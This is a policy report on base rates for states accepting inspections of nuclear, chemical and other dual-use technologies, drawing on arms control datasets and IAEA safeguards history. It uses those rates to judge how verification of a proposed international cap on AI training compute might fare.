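# How often states accept voluntary inspections of dual-use technology, and what the record suggests for caps on AI compute

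## What counts as accepting inspections, and what would a compute cap ask for?

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A reactor can supply a city with electricity or produce plutonium for a bomb, and a plant that makes pesticides can, with some changes, make nerve agents. Governments that want assurance about each other's intentions have therefore sometimes agreed to admit international inspectors or officials from a rival state. Others have refused, or have agreed and later stopped allowing inspections.

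Several groups now propose similar inspections for artificial intelligence (AI), to check an international limit on the computing power it uses. The example here is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. They concede that the political will for their plan does not yet exist. It was still missing in September 2026. According to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, President Trump rejected a slowdown in AI development that month, and the executive who had proposed one admitted that a verifiable US-China limit may not be achievable.

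### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred, and those cases are called the reference class. A forecaster estimating whether a new agreement will include inspections can start from the share of earlier agreements that included them, then adjust for whatever makes the new case unusual.

The base rate depends mostly on which arrangements count as "comparable". *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five: international nuclear inspections, the START treaties on American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, the ban on chemical weapons, the ban on biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate their export controls. Inspectors visit sites under the nuclear, START and chemical arrangements but not the other two, so the base rate is 3 in 5, or 60%.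 Excluding Wassenaar, because it concerns sales and not facilities, raises the rate to 3 in 4, or 75%. Of those four, only the nuclear and chemical arrangements let inspectors into civilian industry, so counting only that kind of inspection lowers the rate to 2 in 4.

The history is the same in all three calculations. Counting states instead of agreements moves the answer further still, since the chemical weapons ban alone has 193 members. (Wasil and colleagues chose their five cases for the lessons in them and not as a representative sample, so nobody should use these percentages as a forecast.)

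### Two treaties and their inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and they promise not to pass their weapons to anyone. All other members promise not to acquire such weapons, and they accept inspection of their peaceful nuclear work. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty and acquired weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew and acquired them too.

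The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Its "safeguards" are the measures it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. It monitors over 700 declared facilities, partly through some 1,400 surveillance cameras. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, but its 35-member board can refer a state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

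The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, by contrast bans chemical weapons for every member alike and requires members to destroy any stocks they hold. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visits declared sites and watches the destruction. It can also carry out a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit that one member requests because it suspects another of a violation. Wasil and colleagues report that the notice is 12 hours and that the accused state has no right to refuse.

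### Three meanings of "voluntary"

People call all sorts of inspection arrangements voluntary, and they mean at least three things by it.

One form of acceptance is a non-binding promise. Six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* explains that the document has no legal force. Breaking such a promise may embarrass a company, but it is not illegal.

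A state can also accept inspections by joining an opt-in treaty, which binds its members but which no state has to join. Nearly every treaty is voluntary in this sense, so calling one voluntary is not very informative by itself. The label is more useful for optional additions to a treaty system, such as the Additional Protocol, which a state that has already accepted IAEA safeguards can sign to give the agency more information and wider access.

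Some binding agreements let the state choose which facilities are open to inspection. The NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to open any facilities, but each can conclude a voluntary offer agreement with the IAEA. The state voluntarily lists facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect.

Some cases fit none of these well. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, yet it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

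What belongs in a count of "voluntary inspections that later became binding" depends on the meaning of "voluntary". If it means non-binding, the count covers promises that became law. For opt-in treaties, it covers states that joined late, and for voluntary offers, it covers states that lengthened their lists or gave up control of them. There is no reason to expect these changes to happen at the same rate.

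### How much access, and to whose facilities

States accept inspections to different degrees, which a yes-or-no answer wouldn't show. The scale below runs from no oversight to something close to a right of search.

| Level | What the state has agreed to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No oversight | A weapons laboratory outside every agreement |
| 1 | Self-reporting | Biological Weapons Convention |
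| 2 | Visits by invitation, or at sites the state picks | Voluntary offer agreements |
| 3 | Routine inspection of declared facilities | IAEA safeguards on a declared reactor |
| 4 | Short-notice access beyond declared sites | CWC challenge inspections |

Level 1 can fail completely. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal process for inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the work. Level 3 is much stronger, but routine visits can confirm that a declaration is true without confirming that it is complete. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA's inspectors, revealed Iran's secret nuclear work. Level 4 is meant to check that declarations are complete.

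The levels record what a state has agreed to, which may differ from the access it gives inspectors. Russia halted American inspections under New START in August 2022 but did not announce that it was suspending its participation in the treaty until February 2023, so for six months its level overstated the access it allowed.

A state can accept different levels of inspection depending on who owns the facility, so it helps to rate private industry, the state's civilian facilities, and its military facilities separately. A nuclear-weapon state might be at level 2 for its civilian reactors and level 0 for its warhead plants, and an average would not describe either accurately. The CWC has the broadest scope, since a member can request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory, whoever owns it.

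### Compute, caps and reporting thresholds

"Compute" means the processing power needed to train or run an AI system. In training, a developer builds the system by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, the total number of calculations (floating-point operations) in a training run, from FLOPS, the speed of the hardware in operations per second.

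The hardware consists mostly of AI chips, which are processors that specialise in this arithmetic. A common yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second in a standard 16-bit number format and roughly twice as many in a less precise 8-bit format. Large data centres hold the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s.

A reporting threshold and a compute cap can be set at the same amount of compute but have very different effects. A developer whose training run exceeds a reporting threshold must notify someone or accept extra scrutiny but may then continue, whereas a cap forbids any run above it. The FLOP thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and a former US executive order trigger scrutiny and do not cap compute. Andrea Miotti and a co-author had earlier proposed a cap in their draft of *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would mainly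 ban building AI systems above a set amount of compute.

Caps probably need more inspection than reporting rules do. Hiding a run from a reporting rule mostly gains a developer privacy, but hiding one from a cap gains it a system that its rivals have agreed to do without. Those rivals will want evidence that no such run is taking place anywhere, which self-reporting cannot provide.

A cap can apply to each training run, each facility or a whole country. Another design, from Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable, from 66% down to 20% in their illustration.

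### The November 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues wrote a full legal text, with commentary, meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead as the only initial members of an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body under it would coordinate the monitoring.

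The draft sets its limits per training run:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP on "post-training", meaning further training of an existing model. Any model that predates the agreement falls under this limit.
- A run of more than 10^22 FLOP needs a report in advance, including all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
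- Smaller runs need no permission.

The draft sets a cap and, below it, requires approval that either government's inspector can withhold, which is stricter than a reporting threshold. The Technical Body may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The cap is well below the amount of compute developers already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Companies would have to reduce the compute they use, not just stop increasing it. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for such cuts. Navies scrapped dozens of large warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and each side gave up more than 4,000 warheads under START I. Both treaties covered weapons that governments owned, whereas most AI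 chips belong to companies that are making money with them.

The draft also controls chips so that the limit on training can be enforced. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a facility that the state has declared to the Technical Body. States have 120 days to find these clusters and move them. They must update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before transferring chips. Owners keep their property. Large data centres can stay where they are with monitoring equipment added, but most smaller clusters would move, and their owners would use them remotely.

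The number 16 comes from arithmetic on how long a hidden cluster would need. If the chips run at half their 8-bit speed, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second:

10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

A cheater with 16 chips would need a week to reach the level that requires approval and two years to reach the cap. With 100,000 chips, reaching the cap would take under three hours, which is why the draft starts with the largest sites.

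Two problems weaken this reasoning, and the paper itself raises the more serious one. It cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After two years that is a factor of nine, so the same 16 chips could do in under three months what had taken two years. The draft therefore also restricts research, and to verify those restrictions it proposes interviews with scientists and auditors inside certain organisations, which goes beyond inspecting facilities. The other problem is that, in an appendix, authorities are expected to register clusters of around 16 chips only in the second year, long after the 120-day deadline in the main text.

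### Where the draft falls on the scale

For declared facilities, the draft would require more than ordinary level 3. States would accept continuous on-site verification through some mix of resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared workloads. If the Technical Body could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now.

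The scope covers all three kinds of facility. The rule on clusters makes no exception for government computers, and the commentary specifically mentions the data centres of armies and intelligence agencies. Inspections at those sites would use more automated checks and give foreigners less physical access. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent. Inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a former missile plant and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the plant. Checking chips from outside a site would be harder, because a chip's appearance does not reveal how it is being used.

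Beyond declared sites, the draft provides for challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 a year in any one country. Each one needs the consensus of the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The rules on these inspections don't take the vote away from a member under suspicion, so either country could block a visit to its own territory. The provision is therefore level 4 for other members, but closer to level 2, a visit by invitation, for the two countries that matter most.

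If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement, was stricter and would have let a 15-member council approve challenge inspections by majority vote. The later version's looser rule presumably makes the agreement easier for Washington and Beijing to sign, but it leaves each relying on its own satellites and spies to find hidden sites in the other. Refusing an inspection would itself arouse suspicion, though, and the later version allows sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against a state that seems to be building superintelligence.

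Even with that veto, the draft reverses the arrangement under the NPT, where the strongest states have the lightest inspection duties. Under the draft, they would be the first to open their facilities, including military ones. Past cases in which small or non-nuclear states accepted level 3 may therefore be of little use in forecasting what the United States and China would do.

Scher and colleagues do not expect anyone to adopt all this at once. They sketch a hypothetical path, modelled on how earlier agreements developed, in which the two governments begin with joint declarations and limited disclosures, move on to yearly confidential reports on data centres and notice of large training runs, and test verification methods before agreeing to binding limits. That path rises from level 1 to level 3 or 4 on the scale, so the relevant base rate is the share of states that started low and kept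 moving up.

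## How often do arms control agreements include inspections?

About a quarter of arms control agreements let outsiders check what a state declares. That figure comes from a database of 128 agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, maintained by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. In April 2026, some 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days working with the data, and several teams published short articles on their results.

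*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts arms control agreements into four levels of oversight. Under "verified compliance", outsiders have a right of access and can confirm what a state reports about itself. Under "demonstrated compliance", states report on themselves and nobody checks. "Consultation" lets members raise concerns but gives them no binding way to settle them. The largest group, about 50 agreements or nearly 40% of the total, has no oversight. On this report's scale from 0 to 4, agreements with only consultation and those with no oversight would both be at level 0, since neither kind obliges a state to report anything.

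Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, count 99 mechanisms for verified compliance in 31 agreements. A mechanism is a single provision for checking something, and a treaty can have many of them. The share of agreements with at least one is:

31 ÷ 128 ≈ 24%

If both teams drew the line in the same place, about 47 agreements (37%) are left with self-reporting or consultation.

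The 24% figure is probably somewhat high as a rate for inspections in the ordinary sense. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) also use 31 agreements from the database in *Trust but Quantify*, presumably the same ones, and these include the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Wan and Tefera's team lists the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) among the great achievements of independent inspection. But the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to monitor SALT I and did not admit inspectors, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

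The 40% figure for agreements with no oversight also needs caution, because an agreement can lack monitoring provisions and still be easy to monitor. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without providing for inspections, but members could tell fairly well whether the others were complying. Large warships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new battleship.

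### Most of the inspected agreements come from one decade

According to Wan, Tefera and colleagues, states concluded 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. If the teams counted the same agreements, these are 19 of the 31, and the other 12 are older. The earliest mechanism on Chennery and colleagues' timeline dates from 1959, so states would have added about four such agreements a decade from then until the 1990s.

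The two agreements from the 2010s are New START and, presumably, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The United States withdrew from the JCPOA, and New START expired in February 2026 with no successor.

Did states stop making agreements after 2000, or did they make them without inspections? At least some of the change was of the latter kind. A group of governments began negotiating a ban on cluster munitions in 2007, outside the UN forum where any one state could block progress, and 111 states signed the result. It does not appear among the verified agreements, since there are none from that decade. (The United States, Russia and China did not sign it.)

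New inspections can still take place when no new agreements are signed. The Chemical Weapons Convention counts once in the total for the 1990s, no matter how many states joined later, which is a serious gap for forecasting how states behave.

These counts also come from only two days' work. The database has been in development for longer. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a first release in June 2024 and an extended one in June 2025, with a separate dataset for verification mechanisms. Magnus Öberg and Siri Jansson, who work on the database, have a chapter forthcoming on verification since the 19th century. Until independent researchers have repeated the decade counts, the safest reading is that agreements with inspections were concentrated in the 1990s and have been rare since, and the exact numbers deserve little weight.

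### Who inspects whom

When two states make an agreement, they nearly always do the inspecting themselves. Chennery and colleagues give their results mostly as percentages, from which one can work back to the number of mechanisms:

| Who does the checking | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Another party to the agreement | 58 | 20 |
| An institution | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 61 | 38 |

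Of the 18 institutional mechanisms in multilateral agreements, 10 belong to a body the treaty set up, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate, and the other 8 to an outside body.

Institutions run 21 of the 99 mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 that deal with challenges, where one state suspects another. If each challenge provision counts as one mechanism, 43% of institutional mechanisms deal with challenges, compared with 5% of those in which states inspect each other. Institutional inspectors also tend to have access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other tend to look more closely at particular items.

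When two rivals have inspected each other, they have mostly checked things already declared, such as by counting and examining missiles. International bodies carry out most short-notice searches for something hidden. A compute cap between Washington and Beijing would need such searches if either side feared secret data centres, but under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, either government could block them.

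Chennery and colleagues conclude that, in the near term, policymakers should give priority to "bilateral government-to-lab oversight" while preparing for an international inspectorate. This conclusion goes well beyond their data, because the 58 bilateral mechanisms involve one government checking another, whereas a government that inspects an AI laboratory on its own territory is regulating a company.

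### How strong the inspections are

To compare the strength of these arrangements, Wan, Miars and colleagues give each agreement a score from 0 to 100 based on six variables:

- the number of mechanisms (weight 2.0)
- how deep the inspectors' access goes (2.0)
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or reject them (1.5)
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5)
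- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties (a lower weight)
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means, such as satellites (a lower weight)

The highest-scoring agreements are START I (58.7), New START (56.8), the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (53.7) and the JCPOA (48.8). The lowest-scoring are the Biological Weapons Convention (18.8), the Antarctic Treaty (17.4) and the Seabed Treaty (13.8). Agreements on high-risk weapons average 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, with big exceptions. Biological weapons are among the most dangerous, yet the treaty banning them scores near the bottom. The Open Skies treaty scores 36.5, above the average for the high-risk group.

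The team attributes the exceptions to politics, since Washington and Moscow each had the incentive and the ability to demand rigorous checks from the other. It also finds that multilateral agreements have weaker verification even when the weapons are equally dangerous. Part of the difference between bilateral and multilateral agreements may come from the team's weights, though. The number of mechanisms has the highest weight, and bilateral agreements have 61 of the 99 mechanisms. The use of independent inspectors, which is far more common in multilateral agreements, has a lower weight. The team's online tool lets users give independence more weight and see how much the ranking changes.

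Three of the four strongest arrangements in the ranking were treaties between Washington and Moscow, so they are closer to one observation about those two rivals than to three observations about rivals in general. They therefore offer less encouragement for a US-China agreement than their number might suggest. Strong verification also did not make the treaties permanent. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START expired in 2026.

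### A broader list of agreements

In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, nearly 100 more than Uppsala does. That is fewer than one a year, and she notes that this makes arms control only somewhat more common than war between states.

Her list is longer mainly because she defines arms control broadly, as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. The cooperation has to be set out in writing, but not necessarily in a treaty. She counts demilitarised zones and the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany.

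Suppose all 31 of the Uppsala agreements with verified compliance are also on her list. They would make up:

31 ÷ 225 ≈ 14%

The true share must be higher, because her wider definition adds inspections as well as agreements. For example, the Allies closely supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, decades before the first of the Uppsala mechanisms. This counts as a case of inspection, but Germany hardly accepted it voluntarily. An estimate of what powerful states will agree to voluntarily should exclude agreements that winners imposed on losers, even if this makes the sample smaller.

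Wan and Tefera's team thinks inspections require mutual trust at a moment when both sides are highly vulnerable. Vaynman instead argues that political upheaval makes rivals less sure of each other's intentions, and that this doubt makes a closely monitored deal worth trying. Either explanation could fit a surge of agreements at the end of the Cold War, so we can't tell from the dates alone which is right.

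### The denominator problem

All the rates so far are shares of the agreements that states reached. They leave out failed negotiations, including those that failed because one side would not accept inspectors, so they may overstate how often states accept inspections.

Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, offers a partial remedy. Her dataset covers all arms control agreements that anyone proposed since 1945, with the dates of signature and entry into force for those that got that far. With such data a forecaster can break the rate into steps:

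share of proposals that become signed agreements with inspections = share of proposals signed × share of signed agreements with inspections

The Uppsala figure of 24% can stand in for the last term. If states signed half of all proposals, the result would be 12%, and if they signed one in five, about 5%. (Those two signing rates are only illustrations, not findings from Kreps's data.)

It is hard to decide what counts as one proposal. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have learned too much. In 1987 both sides signed the INF Treaty, which had narrower inspections. This could count as one proposal that succeeded after changes, or as one failure and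 one success. Governments also propose sweeping disarmament plans that they don't expect anyone to accept. Including those would lower the success rate without making it a much better measure of how often states accept serious offers.

The cases that Coe and Vaynman discuss show how much the failures matter. Grouped by negotiation, they look like this:

| Negotiation | Result |
|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Agreement without inspections |
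| Land and air forces, 1920s and 1930s | No agreement |
| US-Soviet "Freeze" talks, 1964 | No agreement |
| SALT I | Agreement without inspections |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | Agreement with inspections |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No agreement |

Of the three agreements, one had inspections, a rate of 33%. Of the seven negotiations, also one did, which is 14%. Treating the two rounds on intermediate-range missiles as a single negotiation gives 17%. Coe and Vaynman picked these cases to test a theory about why inspections are hard to agree on, so none of the percentages should be taken as an estimate for arms control in general. (Iraq is an awkward entry in any case. UN inspectors did work there, but they came after a lost war, and Iraq obstructed the most intrusive visits.)

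The widest denominator includes every occasion on which states could have tried to reach an agreement, whether or not anyone proposed one. Coe and Vaynman have this denominator in mind when they call arms control "exceedingly rare", because countries build weapons all the time, mostly under no agreed limits. An occasion on which nothing happened leaves no text or date, so researchers have to construct the list. Vaynman's dataset, as the index to her book indicates, is organised by pairs of states and includes pairs that reached no agreement. Vaynman and Volpe start from weapon technologies instead.

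Rates on this basis can become tiny. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states form ten pairs. From 1970 to 2025, that makes 560 combinations of a pair and a year. START I, New START and the INF Treaty were all agreements between one of these pairs, so counting only those three gives:

3 ÷ 560 ≈ 0.5% per pair per year

Adding some lesser agreements would raise this a little. But it would stay far below 24%.

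The right rate depends on what is being forecast. The 24% rate for signed agreements would fit if the United States and China had already agreed to cap AI compute and the only open question were whether the text would include inspections. A forecast of whether an inspected cap will exist at all by some date also has to count failed proposals and the years in which nobody proposed anything. Using 24% for that forecast would assume that the two countries had already reached an agreement, which is the hardest part.

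The 2018 article *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* describes how states that worry about cheating have more reason to want binding rules, but those rules also constrain them. If talks tend to fail where governments most want strong checks, the signed agreements will overrepresent cases in which checks were easy or unnecessary.

### From signature to ratification

Most treaties bind a state only if, after signing, it also ratifies them, which means accepting them as law, often after a vote in parliament. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) uses the Uppsala data to measure the ratification gap, the share of signatories that have not ratified. The gap is 28% for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 27% for the Outer Space Treaty and 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty. It is 100% for the JCPOA, because the negotiators made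 it a political agreement so that it would not need the US Senate's approval.

Some of these figures are already out of date. UN records now show that 25 of the 143 signatories of the Arms Trade Treaty (17%) and 21 of the 95 signatories of the nuclear weapons ban (22%) have yet to ratify. So delay explains part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, since the Outer Space Treaty dates from 1967.

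The team found no sign that states hesitate more over treaties with intrusive inspections. They used the number of verification mechanisms as a proxy for intrusiveness and found no statistically significant relationship with the ratification gap. Treaties with more mechanisms had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was weak. The team suggests that credible checks may give governments confidence that others will comply.

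This is mildly good news for anyone proposing a treaty with inspections, but it covers only the states that signed. A government that strongly objects to inspectors can refuse to sign, so the ratification gap doesn't count it. The number of mechanisms is also a crude measure of intrusiveness, since one right to search anywhere can be more intrusive than ten visits to declared sites.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that domestic politics explains more than treaty design does. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The researchers also say that the arms control record is a limited guide to AI, because an AI company might move to a country with looser rules to escape inspection, while an army cannot.

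## How did nuclear safeguards spread from single shipments to whole countries?

Counting nuclear safeguards agreements can hide large differences in what they cover. Safeguards began in the 1950s as clauses in deals for single reactors and batches of fuel. By June 2026, 185 states had at some point brought into force an agreement putting all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA inspection.

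Fischer (2007), a historian of the IAEA, dates the first public proposal for safeguards to November 1945, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share basic research on atomic energy once acceptable safeguards existed. President Eisenhower proposed an international agency in December 1953, mainly to shrink American and Soviet stocks of bomb material until neither side could launch a knock-out blow. By 1957, as Fischer recalls in *Looking back*, none of the agency's four planned tasks looked likely soon. The United States and the Soviet Union kept arming, and the inspectors went to other countries' reactors instead.

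### Inspection as part of the price

Few countries in the 1950s could build a reactor without help, and the main Western source of enriched uranium was the United States. From 1955, the United States signed dozens of bilateral agreements to supply research reactors, fuel and training. Each buyer promised to use them only for peaceful purposes and generally had to let American officials check.

Some sellers did not require inspections. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor in exchange for a promise of peaceful use. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in May 1974.

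The IAEA first applied safeguards in 1959, to three tonnes of uranium for a research reactor in Japan. Its first general rules followed in 1961 and applied only to small reactors. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the fuller system that the agency adopted in 1965. The agency extended this system in 1966 to reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, and in 1968 to plants that make fuel.

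A state could come under this system by receiving help through the agency, by buying from another state and joining the seller in asking the agency to inspect, or by volunteering some of its own activities for inspection. In the 1960s, the United States used such joint requests to hand many of its bilateral inspections over to the agency.

Inspections followed the material. Plutonium from a safeguarded reactor was also under safeguards, and inspectors could follow it into a plant that processed it. But they could not inspect a plant that the state had built for itself and fed only with its own uranium.

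The number of visits depended on how useful the material would be for a bomb, which the rules measured in "effective kilograms". Plutonium counted at its full weight. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula was:

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

A research reactor with 10 kg of uranium enriched to 20% held 0.4 effective kilograms. Inspectors were allowed no routine inspections there unless the reactor could also produce more than a kilogram of plutonium a year. A power reactor with 80 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3% held 72 effective kilograms, and inspectors had a right of access at all times to any reactor with more than 60.

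### Euratom and private companies

Western Europe had already gone further. In 1958 Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands set up Euratom, a common organisation for developing nuclear energy. Its inspectors had the right to access civilian sites, records and staff at any time.

Euratom's rules applied directly to companies. An operator, private or state-owned, had to describe its plant to Euratom's Commission and report on its nuclear material. The Commission could punish a company by withdrawing its material or by putting the company under outside management for up to four months. But the six governments kept military material out of the system, which suited France because it was building its first bomb.

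Euratom's member states also got something in return for accepting its inspections. Under a 1958 agreement, the United States supplied Euratom with fuel and let Euratom's inspectors check it in place of American ones. Governments presumably found it easier to admit inspectors from an organisation they ran themselves.

### From items to countries

The NPT, which opened for signature in July 1968, required each member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the material in its peaceful nuclear activities, whether imported or produced at home. Mexico accepted such safeguards slightly earlier than the NPT's members, under a separate treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Its first agreement covering all such material took effect in September 1968, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols*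 (2023).

In 1971 the IAEA's board approved a model text for the NPT agreements, known as INFCIRC/153. The only parties to each agreement are the agency and a government. The government must keep national accounts of nuclear material and make sure that inspectors can do their work, so it writes record-keeping and access requirements into its laws and operators' licences. A private electricity company in Japan could therefore come under international inspection without making any international promise itself.

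On the 0-to-4 scale, a comprehensive agreement is level 3 for civilian facilities, whoever owns them, and largely level 0 for military ones. A state may withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as a submarine's reactor. *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a statement by the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, describes continuing talks on how this exception would work for Australia's planned nuclear-powered submarines.

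### How material accounting works

The inspectors work much like auditors:

1. The state describes each facility's design and sends a first report listing all its nuclear material, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect.
2. The state and the agency divide facilities into "material balance areas", for which they can measure what enters and leaves.
3. Operators record every change, and the state reports the changes within 30 days of the end of each month.
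4. At intervals the operator measures everything present, and the state reports the result.
5. Inspectors compare the reports with the operator's records and take their own measurements and samples.

The central calculation is a subtraction:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds only 597 kg, the missing 3 kg does not prove theft, since material sticks in pipes and instruments are imprecise. A 1% error in measuring the 1,000 kg received could put the records off by 10 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so an error of that size could hide the theft of enough material to make one.

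Seals and cameras help close this gap. If a seal on a container is intact, inspectors don't have to measure the contents again, and a camera can show whether anyone moved a fuel cask between visits. In 2025 the agency checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

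### What West German and Japanese industry feared

West Germany and Japan had ambitious civilian nuclear programmes, and their companies worried about espionage. Inspectors might come from competing countries or, in West Germany's case, from the Soviet bloc, and take home what they learned about new reactors or enrichment methods. Competitors in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would face no such inspections.

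Engineers at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in West Germany developed an answer. Instruments would follow the flow of material at a few points, and inspectors would have little reason to see the rest of the plant. The NPT's preamble endorsed this idea, and the model agreement added several other protections:

| Worry | Limit in the model agreement |
|---|---|
| Inspectors see valuable equipment | On routine visits they may go only to agreed "strategic points" and see the records |
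| Designs leak | Inspectors can examine the most sensitive design information on the state's premises, without taking it away |
| One step in a process is a trade secret | The state can ask for a separate balance area around it |
| An inspector may be a spy | The state can reject that person, though the IAEA's board may act if repeated refusals impede inspections |
| Visits disrupt production | Visits stay at the necessary minimum, at most a sixth of a person-year for each reactor |

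Euratom's members also objected to a second set of inspectors repeating the work of their own. They signed a joint agreement with the IAEA in April 1973 under which the agency makes use of Euratom's accounts and checks its findings. It took effect in February 1977. Japan, which had insisted on treatment as good as Euratom's, followed in December 1977. (An American offer to open civilian plants at home helped with the complaint about competitors.)

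These protections also limited what inspectors could find. Iraq had a comprehensive agreement from February 1972, but routine inspections of its declared sites did not reveal the secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but only after consulting the state, and any dispute about access could go to arbitration. The failure in Iraq led to the optional Additional Protocol.

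### How quickly states accepted

The table counts each state once, in the decade when its first comprehensive agreement under the NPT or an equivalent treaty took effect. It comes from the IAEA's 2023 list, with three later additions:

| Period | New states |
|---|---|
| 1970s | 65 |
| 1980s | 19 |
| 1990s | 46 |
| 2000s | 32 |
| 2010s | 14 |
| 2020 to June 2026 | 9 |
| Total | 185 |

Mexico appears under the 1970s because its NPT agreement dates from 1973. Part of the rise in the 1990s came from new countries, as 12 of the 46 were successors to the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia or Czechoslovakia.

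Many states were late in bringing their safeguards agreements into force. The NPT gave its founding members about two years, until early March 1972. At least 40 states without nuclear weapons had ratified the treaty when it took effect, but only about ten, at most a quarter, had an agreement in force by the deadline. Liberia and Somalia both ratified in March 1970, but Liberia's agreement took effect in 2018 and Somalia's in 2026.

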